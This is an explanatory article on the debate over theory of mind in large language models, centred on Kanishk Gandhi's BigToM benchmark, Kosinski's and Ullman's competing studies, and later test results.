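# Kanishk Gandhi and the debate over theory of mind in large language models

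## What did Kosinski claim, and why did Ullman disagree?

Kanishk Gandhi is a computer scientist and cognitive scientist who earned a doctorate at Stanford University under Noah Goodman. Stanford's profile *Kanishk Gandhi* now lists a postdoctoral position in computer science. Gandhi describes the aim of the work as "building machines that understand people".

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Testing for it is one way to ask whether a machine understands people. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term to psychology in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees, and researchers who study children soon adopted it. In early 2023, researchers began to argue over whether large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text, have this ability. Gandhi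 and colleagues joined the debate some months later with their own test, BigToM.

Theory of mind is hard to measure. Most of what people believe is true, so a child who knows nothing about minds can often say what someone believes by reporting the facts. Psychologists therefore use the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something the reader knows is false. The reader must say what the character thinks or will do.

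The task has two classic forms. In the unexpected-contents task, also called the Smarties task, a container holds something other than what its label or shape suggests. In one version, a bag contains only popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. The right answer is that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. In the unexpected-transfer task, best known as the Sally–Anne test, an object moves while a character is away. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark then moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home not knowing the cat was moved, so he should look for it in the basket.

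### Kosinski's preprint

Both stories come from *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, a February 2023 preprint by Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford. Kosinski (2023) gave a series of models 20 stories of each kind. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories, because the classic versions were probably in the models' training text.

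Kosinski gave a model a story and an unfinished sentence, then recorded the probability it assigned to each candidate word. After the popcorn story, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" at 99%. It gave "popcorn" 100% when the sentence concerned the real contents, so the first answer was not simply an error about what the bag held. Kosinski worried that the word "believes" might hint at a mistake, so he added a prompt without it, about what Sam is delighted to have found and loves eating, and the model gave "chocolate" 82%. In the cat story, it gave "basket" 98% both for where John thinks the cat is and for where he will look.

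To check whether word counts alone could produce these answers, Kosinski also shuffled the words of each of the two stories 10,000 times. GPT-3.5 gave the right pattern of three answers for 3% of the shuffled bag stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. When it was given the unshuffled stories one sentence at a time, its predictions changed with the plot. For example, after Mark moved the cat while John watched, it predicted that John would look in the new place.

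Scores on the whole set of stories rose with each generation of models. The first large GPT-3 model, from 2020, solved about 40% of the stories, and its January 2022 successor solved 70%. GPT-3.5 solved 90%, and GPT-4, which Kosinski added when it came out in March 2023, solved 95%. Kosinski compared these scores with children's results and put GPT-3.5 at the level of seven-year-olds, though in the first version of the preprint he had put it at the level of nine-year-olds.

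As far as Kosinski could tell, nobody had deliberately built theory of mind into the models. He suggested that it "may have" emerged as a by-product of training them to continue human writing, which is full of people with differing beliefs, because tracking those beliefs would help with the task. Alternatively, the models might have solved the tests by exploiting some unknown regularity in language. Kosinski thought this would be just as remarkable, because it would mean that the tests do not measure theory of mind. Children might also be solving them without it, which would cast doubt on decades of research.

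### Eight small changes

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied soon afterwards in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He kept Kosinski's procedure and the same GPT-3.5 model, but changed one or two details at a time in the popcorn and cat stories. Researchers call such a change a perturbation, meaning a small edit that either changes the correct answer or should leave it the same, in a way a person would easily follow. Ullman chose edits after which the character should no longer hold the false belief. Each story had two prompts, one that named the belief and one that tested it indirectly, through what Sam loves eating or where the character will look for the cat.

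| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer, belief prompt | Probability of the wrong answer, indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her the bag holds popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
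| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 favoured the wrong word in fifteen of the sixteen cells. The exception was the indirect prompt for the transparent bag, where "popcorn" led with 58%. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported an error there too. Ullman traced the difference to a stray double space before one sentence of the story, which was enough to put "chocolate" ahead at 53%.

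Several of the edits change whether a character can perceive a fact. Ullman tried making this more obvious, but the model still answered incorrectly both when John looked carefully around the room and when the cat's tail stuck out of an ordinary, opaque box. In other edits, the character can see no more than before, but someone tells them the truth.

Ullman's eight variations are not equally strong evidence. When Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no basis for any belief about its contents, but the model must still supply a word. Ullman requires only that the word not be "chocolate". A model may fail the version with the cat on the basket because it handles "on" and "in" badly, as Ullman allows. The question about Mark seems to me the most damaging, because it involves no new object or conversation and is only about the other man in the room. One added line, that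 neither man knows what happened while they were away, might mislead a hasty reader, but Mark moved the cat before leaving. A system that had learned from many Sally–Anne stories that people look where the object is not would give the same answer as GPT-3.5.

### Why a few failures might outweigh many successes

Kosinski reported a score of 90% on 40 stories. Ullman had eight counter-examples and expected the objection that they were outliers, which his paper answers with an analogy. Suppose a machine is said to have learned to multiply. It answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be wrong to average the results and report a success rate above 99%, because the failure suggests that the machine memorised a table instead of learning a general method, which would also have worked on the larger numbers.

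Ullman also argues that investigators should start with a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none, in clouds and wind as well as in software. This is a view about evidence, and Ullman grants that silicon could in principle replicate any human mental ability.

Ullman gives two answers to the dilemma. The first is that it had not yet arisen, because the models of early 2023 failed the tests when the stories were changed slightly. The second concerns future models that pass every variation. Ullman argues that even then, one may accept the tests as valid for children but doubt them for machines, because people judge minds partly by the process that probably produced the answers. For example, it would be rude to ignore a person who wishes a visitor a nice day, but a recorded voice saying the same words deserves no reply. Children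 have encountered far less text than a language model has, and researchers have reason to think that children and models are built differently.

That second answer removes the dilemma, but if passing the tests does not settle the matter, something else has to. Ullman does not say what evidence about a model's inner workings would be enough. He also declines to supply a systematic benchmark, because he fears that models would simply learn it. Two years later, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, still found the evidence mixed.

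### Kosinski's revision

Kosinski rebuilt the study and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2024 under a plainer title, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. The main addition was the true-belief control, a minimally changed version of a false-belief story in which the character knows the truth. A model that always answers that the character is wrong fails this control. The first study did not include such controls in its scoring.

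Each of the 40 tasks now had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and reversed copies of all four, in which, for example, the popcorn and the chocolate change places. Each scenario had two prompts, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to get credit for the task. A model that guessed between two words would pass a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

GPT-3.5, which Kosinski calls GPT-3-davinci-003, fell from 90% to 20%. Kosinski attributes the fall to the controls, but the supplementary figures show that the model solved only 60% of the stories without any controls once they had been corrected at the reviewers' request. Adding the controls brought the score down to 20%. ChatGPT-4 fell from 95% in the March 2023 version to 75% in the June version, and the June score matches that of six-year-olds in earlier studies. In one of the controls that ChatGPT-4 passed,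 the protagonist knows the truth, which is close to Ullman's case of the trusted friend.

All-or-nothing scoring widens the gap between models' scores. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of single prompts right would solve about 19% of the tasks, and one that got 98% right would solve about 72%. Real errors cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but a model that scored 20% on this test could still have answered most of the prompts correctly.

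Kosinski also infers too much from the 0.98 correlation between the eleven models' scores on the two kinds of task, which he takes as a sign that a single ability drives both. Several models solved no tasks and one solved three-quarters of them. Over a range that wide, almost any two skills that improve with newer models would correlate strongly.

All of these scores come from models released between 2018 and 2023. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models trained to reason before answering are more robust on such tasks.

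### White swans

Kosinski also replies to Ullman in the revised paper. Ullman picked two of the 40 tasks and wrote eight stories that one model failed. Kosinski compares these failures to white swans and the tasks a model can solve to black swans. Finding a few white swans does not prove that there are no black ones, or show the proportion of each. Kosinski adds that even a large study could not prove that a model lacks theory of mind, since a test can fail to reject a null hypothesis but cannot prove it. Failures may also have causes unrelated to theory of mind. Poor children once failed an intelligence-test question because they did not know the word "regatta", and a model might fail a story about a glass box because it does not grasp transparency.

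Kosinski is right on the narrow point about frequency, because eight stories cannot establish a failure rate. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) soon tested a broader sample in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. They wrote up to four of Ullman's alterations for each of Kosinski's false-belief stories, along with true-belief versions of the unexpected-contents stories, for a total of 183 questions across the 40 stories. Accuracy fell on the altered stories, and they concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics. Kosinski's own controls gave a similar result for GPT-3.5, the only model Ullman had tested in detail. With the controls added, it failed two-thirds of the tasks it had solved without them.

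The swan comparison also doesn't address Ullman's argument. Ullman accepted that GPT-3.5 solved most of the tasks and asked what kind of process had produced those successes. On that question, a well-chosen failure can be stronger evidence than another twenty passes, as with 213 × 261. If anything, Kosinski's remark about the null hypothesis supports Ullman, because it treats the absence of theory of mind as the default, as Ullman wanted.

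Ullman's argument also has a weakness, which Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism*. They call this style of reasoning the robustness strategy. It assumes that a system with an ability should succeed on every task for which the ability is enough, so failing one such task lowers confidence that the system has the ability. That conclusion follows only if nothing else explains the failure equally well, and people often fail for other reasons. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer two, although they know the Ark was Noah's. The familiar wording triggers the stored answer. GPT-3.5 may have failed the popcorn bag task for a similar reason, despite having the ability.

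I doubt this defence works for the GPT-3.5 of early 2023. A person who falls for the Moses question does not usually fall for seven more like it, and GPT-3.5 gave the stock answer to the belief prompt under all eight of Ullman's changes. The defence fits ChatGPT-4 better because that model solved three-quarters of the tasks under much stricter rules. Ullman's evidence defeats Kosinski's original claim about GPT-3.5 but leaves the later claim about ChatGPT-4 open.

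In July 2025, PNAS published a further objection, a letter by Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) titled *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They apply Morgan's Canon, a rule from the study of animals that recommends explaining behaviour by simpler faculties where possible, and offer learned association as the simpler explanation. They argue that scores jumped so suddenly between models that developers had probably trained the newer ones on such tasks. To check this, they propose using transparent containers, because a model trained on false-belief stories should attribute false beliefs to characters even when they can see what is inside. They give no direct evidence of such training, and both Ullman's stories and Kosinski's controls had already included transparent containers. They also call for tasks whose whole pattern differs from anything in the published literature, whereas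 Kosinski's put new characters and objects into old plots, and they want several independent lines of evidence before anyone credits a model with theory of mind. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply.

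## How does Gandhi's test work, and which side does it support?

Before BigToM, Gandhi had already worked on testing how machines understand people. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, adapted experiments on infants for machine-learning systems. A system watches eight short animations of simple shapes moving around a grid, then judges whether a ninth is surprising.

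One of the tasks comes from a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants of five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear, even though they had seen that movement before. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, so they had apparently expected the hand to go for the ball wherever it was. In the machine version, a system that has learned only the path will wrongly predict the same movement, even when it leads to the other object. The deep-learning models of 2021 did not reason as the infants did.

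The infant tasks cover goals and preferences but not beliefs. For BigToM, Gandhi kept their method of pairing two cases so that a shortcut gives the right answer to one and the wrong answer to the other. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes how each trial in the infant benchmark is scored against a paired episode. Ullman co-wrote a similar benchmark, AGENT, which came out in 2021, the same year as Gandhi's infant benchmark.

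### From one story to 25 questions

In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues built BigToM in three stages. They first drew a causal template, a graph linking what a character perceives, believes, wants and does, with a slot for an event that changes the world. They then gave GPT-4 the template with three examples, and it wrote one sentence for each slot. Finally, they combined the sentences into stories, leaving some out depending on the inference they wanted to test.

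In one story, a barista called Noor wants to make a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, but a coworker who didn't hear the order swaps it for almond milk. The story has two versions, which differ only in a single sentence about whether Noor sees the swap, so each acts as a control for the other. If she sees it, she should believe that the pitcher contains almond milk; otherwise, she should still believe that it contains oat milk.

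Forward inference goes from what a character perceives to a belief or action. In the forward-belief questions, the story reveals whether Noor saw the swap and the model must say what she believes. This amounts to estimating P(belief | percept). In the forward-action questions, the model must predict what she will do, and it has to work out her belief on the way:

P(action | percept, desire) = Σ over beliefs of P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | percept)

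Backward inference goes from an observed action to the belief behind it. Here the story omits whether the character noticed the change and reports what she did next. In another story, a pearl diver called Mei has spotted a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that there is no pearl, and swims away. If Mei then dives down to collect the oyster, she presumably still believes that it contains a pearl. If she searches for another one, she presumably knows that it is empty. By Bayes' rule:

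P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × Σ over percepts of P(belief | percept) × P(percept)

The model must therefore consider both whether Mei saw the octopus and what she would do in either case.

Each of these three inferences comes in a true-belief and a false-belief version, with or without a sentence stating the character's initial belief. Each also includes either the real event or an irrelevant one, such as a musician starting to play. That makes 24 conditions, and a 25th asks only what the character believed at the start. With 200 templates, this gives 5,000 questions, each with two possible answers.

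### What the models got right and wrong

A model that always repeated the character's initial belief would get every false-belief question right. Gandhi and colleagues therefore report a joint score, the share of story pairs in which a model answers both the true-belief and the false-belief version correctly. Always repeating the initial belief scores zero on this measure, and guessing scores 25%.

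The table shows joint scores for models that received no worked example. The first figure in each cell is for stories that omit the initial belief, and the second is for stories that state it.

| Model | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 97% / 90% | 79% / 90% | 40% / 40% |
| Claude 1.3 | 81% / 59% | 27% / 42% | 33% / 15% |
| Claude 2 | 68% / 52% | 34% / 47% | 39% / 24% |
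| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 65% / 25% | 25% / 29% | 24% / 9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% / 31% | 17% / 20% | 18% / 7% |
| LLaMA-65B | 51% / 41% | 45% / 46% | 40% / 34% |

Text-davinci-003 is the GPT-3.5 model that Kosinski and Ullman had argued about, and its results support Ullman. When the story stated the initial belief, the model got 98% of the false-belief questions right but only 27% of the true-belief ones. It usually answered that the character held the old belief even when she had just watched the change happen. Leaving out the sentence about the initial belief raised its true-belief score to 82%, so repeating the stated belief accounted for many of its errors.

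It made the opposite error when predicting actions. With the initial belief stated, it was right in 96% of the true-belief stories but 31% of the false-belief ones, where it usually predicted that characters would act on facts they had no way of knowing. Yet when asked about belief in the false-belief stories, it nearly always attributed the old belief to the character. A model that worked out a belief and used it to predict behaviour would not give contradictory answers so often.

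On belief questions about the stories with irrelevant events, text-davinci-003 had joint scores of 98% or more, which helps to rule out poor reading as the cause. This evidence is limited because nothing relevant changes in those stories, so repeating the initial belief is always correct.

GPT-4 did far better on the forward questions than on the backward ones. The forward results favour Kosinski, because the stories were new, had matched controls, and mostly did not involve moved objects or mislabeled containers. On the backward questions, GPT-4 got both versions right in only 40% of pairs. When the initial belief was stated, it answered 62% of the true-belief questions and 77% of the false-belief questions correctly, which means that it missed both versions in only about 1% of pairs. In the other 59% or so, it attributed the same belief to the character whatever she did, more often assuming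 that she didn't know about the change. When the initial belief was not stated, the proportions were the same, but GPT-4 more often assumed that she did know.

LLaMA-65B matched GPT-4's 40% when the initial belief was omitted, but it got both versions wrong in about 31% of pairs, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### How people did

People also find backward-belief questions hard. Twenty people recruited online answered questions from the versions that state the initial belief, and they got 82% of the true-belief and 72% of the false-belief questions right. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the errors to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had learned of the change.

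They give no joint score for people, but these two figures put it between 54% and 72%. It cannot exceed the lower figure, 72%, and it would be at its minimum, 82% + 72% − 100% = 54%, if nobody ever missed both versions of a story. GPT-4's 40% is below this range.

That comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4, because the participants saw an example first. With one worked example, GPT-4's joint score on the same stories rose to 49%. That is still five points below the lowest possible human score, but with so few participants, the gap is not firm evidence of a difference. When the example also spelled out the reasoning, GPT-4 scored 65%. The researchers discount that result because a model could solve most of the questions by copying the steps, and the participants were not shown any steps to copy.

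The worked example was a false-belief story about a fisherman who doesn't see monkeys tearing his net, and it seems to have pushed GPT-4 towards assuming ignorance. On backward questions without a stated belief, GPT-4's false-belief score rose from 53% to 85%, while its true-belief score fell from 86% to 68%. For other models, the example did more than encourage that assumption. Claude 1.3's joint score on forward action rose from 27% to 88%, with almost no loss on the true-belief stories. A low score without an example may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

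### Can a model write its own test?

GPT-4 wrote the stories and then scored highest on them, which looks circular. It also wrote the answers, because each template has slots for what the character will believe and do depending on whether she notices the event. If GPT-4 misunderstood a situation, it could put the mistake in the answer key and then get a point for repeating it.

Gandhi and colleagues reply that writing a story and answering a question about it are different tasks. The writer has all the facts and works one step at a time, while the model taking the test must infer some of them. To check this, they had Claude 2 write 30 templates, enough for 750 questions. Neither model did noticeably better on questions it had written. GPT-4 got 86.1% of its own questions right and 85.8% of Claude 2's, while Claude 2 got 67.5% of its own and 70.8% of GPT-4's.

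This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not just agreeing with itself, but it doesn't rule out that language models write stories that are easy for other language models. The objection matters most for forward belief, where GPT-4 had to produce the answer while writing the story. It matters less for backward belief, where the question reverses the order in which GPT-4 wrote the sentences and where GPT-4 scored worst.

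Two hundred participants also rated the quality of forward-belief items from BigToM, alongside crowd-sourced questions and stories by researchers, including Kosinski's and Ullman's. They found BigToM's items the easiest to understand, the most coherent and the least ambiguous, though the lead over the researchers' stories was small. Kosinski's stories averaged 4.42 and Ullman's altered versions 3.81. The participants did not rate the backward-belief items, where ambiguity is most likely to matter. But two of BigToM's own authors checked every condition for 100 of the templates and gave average ratings of about 4.3 out of 5 for whether the stories tested what they should.

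The researchers also acknowledge that about 3% of the stories contain commonsense errors, that the sentences tend to follow similar patterns, and that GPT-4 may have given characters stereotyped roles.

### Do the altered stories test theory of mind?

Gandhi and colleagues criticise both sides of the earlier dispute. Kosinski's stories were few and so close to well-known tests that a model might have learned the answers in training. Ullman's had too few control conditions, and they required more than reasoning about beliefs.

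Gandhi and colleagues respond here mainly to the larger set of altered stories by Shapira and colleagues, on which GPT-4 also did poorly. In one, Mark sees a transparent bottle of beer with a label that says "orange juice". Other stories have a label in a foreign language, or someone who tells the character what is really inside. Gandhi and colleagues argue that models fail the transparent-object and foreign-language stories because they miss how the situation changes perceptual access, meaning whether a character can see or otherwise perceive a fact. GPT-4 succeeded when they added a line saying that the character can see through the object, or cannot read the language, though they report no scores for this. Kosinski makes much the same point about transparency in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*.

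One added line supplies information missing from the story, namely which languages a character reads. The other tells the model that Mark can see through the bottle, but the reader is supposed to work out that he can see the beer, since the bottle is transparent and he looks at it. This line therefore supplies the first step of the inference. The model still has to conclude that Mark will believe what he sees rather than what the label says, and GPT-4's success shows that it could do so.

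Failure on Ullman's bag story is harder to blame on a poor grasp of transparency, because the story describes the bag as transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". The reader has to infer only that Sam can see inside too. Developmental psychologists usually treat working out what another person can see as an early part of theory of mind. BigToM's causal template, by contrast, tests reasoning that starts from what the character has already perceived. Asking GPT-4 whether Sam can see the popcorn, before asking what she believes, would show which step it misses.

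BigToM's forward questions do not test that first step, because the stories state whether Noor saw the swap. GPT-4 can therefore do very well on them and still fail on questions about transparent containers. When the backward questions left out what the character had seen, GPT-4's score fell by half or more.

Perceptual access also cannot explain all of Ullman's results, such as GPT-3.5's failures with the trusted friend and with the man who had moved the cat. The explanation fits GPT-4's mistakes better than GPT-3.5's.

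Another reason for caution about the altered stories is that Ullman had not tested his on people, as Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) pointed out in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, later conceded that such stories place extra demands on the reader, and they cite an experiment in which people also did worse on altered versions. But the models in that experiment did significantly worse than the people, so the added difficulty explains only part of the failure.

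### How other researchers have read the result

Kosinski cites BigToM among studies that found abilities resembling theory of mind, but his list also includes the critical study by Shapira and colleagues, so being listed is little evidence that a study supports the positive side. Hu and colleagues also count BigToM as a positive claim, because GPT-4's answers followed human patterns, and Jones and colleagues summarise it as showing that GPT-4 performs similarly to humans. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Anand, Ramesh and colleagues instead stress that GPT-4's performance was "far from consistent" and infer that current models lack stable representations of mental states.

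Both readings have a basis in the original paper, which describes GPT-4 as similar to people but less reliable and reports that the other models struggled. "Similar to humans" is a fair description of GPT-4's forward inferences but overstates how well it makes backward ones. Anand and colleagues' conclusion about current models goes beyond what BigToM's original results can support, because those results cover only models released by 2023.

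*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites the work for the narrower point that prompting a model to reason step by step brings some improvement. But in the original results, such prompting without a worked example helped in some conditions and hurt in others. In the condition that omitted the initial belief, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo's joint score on forward action fell from 17% to 10%.

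## Have later tests confirmed what BigToM found?

Newer models answer nearly all of BigToM's questions correctly. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reprints scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, after they found and corrected errors in the benchmark. The ten models they tested, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, answered between 93.6% and 99.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o scored 98%. If the corrected version keeps the original mix of questions, GPT-4o's joint score on backward belief must have been at least 75%, even if all its errors were on those questions. GPT-4 scored 40% in 2023. The strong forward results have therefore held up on BigToM's own questions, and the backward weakness has mostly gone.

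More recent scores look worse. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve mostly small or older models on nine benchmarks. They started with 1,250 BigToM questions from 50 templates and dropped 50 questions whose stories lacked an event that the answer key relied on. All 50 were true-belief questions of the same type, which suggests a fault in one whole condition. On the remaining 1,200, GPT-3.5 got 86.9% right, and GPT-5.6-Luna, a small 2026 model run at low effort, got 85.1%.

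These scores are plain accuracies, so they cannot be compared with the joint scores of 2023. Half of the 1,200 questions are controls in which nothing relevant changes. A model that always repeated the character's initial belief would get all of the controls and at least half of the other questions right. Its accuracy would be 75% or more, but its joint score would be zero. Six of the twelve models scored between 73.9% and 78.3%, about what such a model would score. The near-tie between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna is also poor evidence that progress has stalled. This version of GPT-3.5 dates from November 2023, some months after BigToM came out, and Chung and colleagues cannot rule out that models had seen the questions in training.

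### Do small changes still cause failures?

The early 2023 version of GPT-3.5 failed on Ullman's altered stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, from January 2026, reports a similar test of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. All four are reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, and the researchers also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. They wrote new stories because newer models might have seen Ullman's. They asked fourteen questions, two for each of seven changes to the stories, and gave a model full marks only if both its answer and its explanation were right.

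On five of the changes, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with reasoning and 7 without it. The other three models scored between 8.5 and 9. Of the remaining two changes, one put the object in a transparent container and the other put it on top of something instead of inside it. GPT-5 got half marks for the transparent container, and every other score on these two changes was zero.

In one of the failed stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should see it there after coming back. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and in its reasoning it called the story a "classic false belief task". The researchers suspect that such stories require the reader to picture the scene, but they did not try the stories on people. A person might reasonably say that Adu would head for the chest before noticing the flower. The researchers asked only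 two questions per change, so the zeros show that a weakness exists but not how common it is.

Both failed changes affect whether a character can perceive a fact, a step that BigToM's forward questions skip. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) also found trouble with perception in a much larger benchmark, *CogToM*. They tested 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025 on 8,513 items in Chinese and English, covering 46 types of task from psychology. Llama 2 models scored around 50% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80%. Most models did very well on emotions and desires, but the median score on perception was about 20%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so this result suggests that models were often drawn to a particular wrong answer.

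The perception tasks include imagining a scene from another person's position, which is harder than knowing that someone can see through glass. The models also had to reply with only a letter, so the result may not hold for models that reason before answering. As with BigToM, one of the tested models helped write the test. GPT-5.1 expanded a few examples of each task into about a hundred, which human annotators then checked.

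Reasoning models do not do better on every theory of mind test. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine models, pairing reasoning models with non-reasoning ones from the same families. The reasoning models did better in every pairing on ToMBench, a broad collection of social questions, but worse in every pairing on ToMATO, which uses conversations between role-playing models. Results were mixed on Hi-ToM, whose questions involve beliefs nested up to four deep, such as what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on Hi-ToM at its lowest reasoning effort and 69% at its highest.

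Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation damages social reasoning, but some of the long responses may have hit a length limit before reaching an answer. Where they could, the researchers capped responses at 2,048 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. The cap would also explain why Qwen3-8B improved from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. It explains the losses on ToMATO less well, since very long wrong answers were rarer there.

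Their finding about answer options bears more directly on BigToM, which always offers two. When they removed the fifteen options from Hi-ToM, DeepSeek R1's score rose from 55% to 69%. In one example, its reasoning also became more orderly, where before it had switched between options in search of one it could justify. Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 56% to 51%, so the options help some models and hinder others.

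### Do good scores carry over to other kinds of test?

Two earlier benchmarks moved away from short stories with a single twist. FANToM, from 2023, uses conversations that people join and leave, so each person hears only part of what is said. ExploreToM, from 2024, uses a program to search for stories that models get wrong. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 67% of ExploreToM's questions correctly.

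The scores collected by Kim and colleagues show that a high mark on BigToM guarantees little. They also tested the models on FANToM and a reworded version of ToMi, a 2019 set of Sally–Anne stories. In the FANToM column, a conversation counts only if the model answered every type of question about it correctly.

| Model | BigToM, corrected | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, true belief | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
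| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 38.5% | 80.5% | 11.1% |
| o1-preview | 98.3% | 100% | 36% | 44.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 97.2% | 99.5% | 28.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.8% | 77.0% | 59.5% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 96.4% | 44.5% | 70.0% | 0% |

On ToMi, o1-preview and o3-mini answered nearly every false-belief question correctly but got most true-belief questions wrong. Gandhi and colleagues had designed BigToM's paired stories to detect this imbalance. The two models showed almost none of it on BigToM, but it reappeared when the stories changed.

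A model may score low on FANToM because it loses track of the conversation, rather than because it reasons badly about beliefs. To separate the two problems, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, had GPT-4o translate each story or conversation into a list of formal actions. They then ran a program to work out the state of the world after each action, and gave GPT-4o the resulting record to answer from. Its average score on single FANToM questions rose from 45% to about 80%, compared with 87.5% for people. They conclude that models lose points on such benchmarks mostly through poor parsing and record-keeping.

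That conclusion overrates the models. The program also records which character has seen each object and heard each remark, and working out who has perceived what is arguably part of theory of mind. Yi and colleagues also inspected 40 of the remaining failures on two other benchmarks. In 27 of them, GPT-4o had a correct record but drew the wrong conclusion about a belief or goal.

Some researchers have dropped the question-and-answer format. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of the same model play a game in which both had to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. The players look for a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for each to expect the other to make it. In one round, one copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and they choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

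The right word depends on which players know the other's profession, and both players are always told which situation they are in. If both know, they should choose "stitches", which suits both professions. If only the tailor knows, the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric or stitches, so the tailor should choose "scalpel", and the surgeon should expect this. If neither knows, the researchers' answer is "bicycle", the word tied to neither profession.

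Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the others did so only 20% to 30% of the time in the second, usually because the informed player ignored what the partner didn't know. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. In some failed games, the models correctly described what both players knew but still chose badly. GPT-3.5 had shown a similar gap between belief and action on BigToM.

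The game is a harder test of using theory of mind than any multiple-choice story, but it is still a pilot, with ten scenarios, all written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no human players. The "bicycle" answer is also debatable, since a player who knows nothing about the partner can only go by how odd the word looks on the list. The logic of the second situation is clearer, and the gap there between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest is large enough to take seriously.

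### Have models simply learned the tests?

Ullman's fear that models would simply learn any systematic benchmark applies to BigToM, because a language model can fill in its template any number of times. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem they call "training away", in which a developer updates a model on the items it failed and the model then passes them without any change in how it works. In Ullman's multiplication analogy, this adds an entry to the memorised table after each mistake. Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models that stay fixed, because outsiders cannot tell how companies update their models.

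Training experiments show how easily this could happen. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on 3,200 questions from ExploreToM and a generator of Hi-ToM stories. They used either reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, or ordinary fine-tuning on the answers themselves. Reinforcement learning raised the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, from 24% to 86% on questions about fourth-order beliefs, although its training had stopped at third-order ones. Fine-tuning raised it to 88%, and GPT-4o scored 46%.

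The smaller models also stopped writing out their reasoning. One model's Hi-ToM score rose from 41% to 79% while its responses became 88% shorter. Lu and colleagues infer that models can pass these benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental states step by step. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that they can pass without writing the steps down, just as people answer the Sally–Anne question without spelling out their reasoning.

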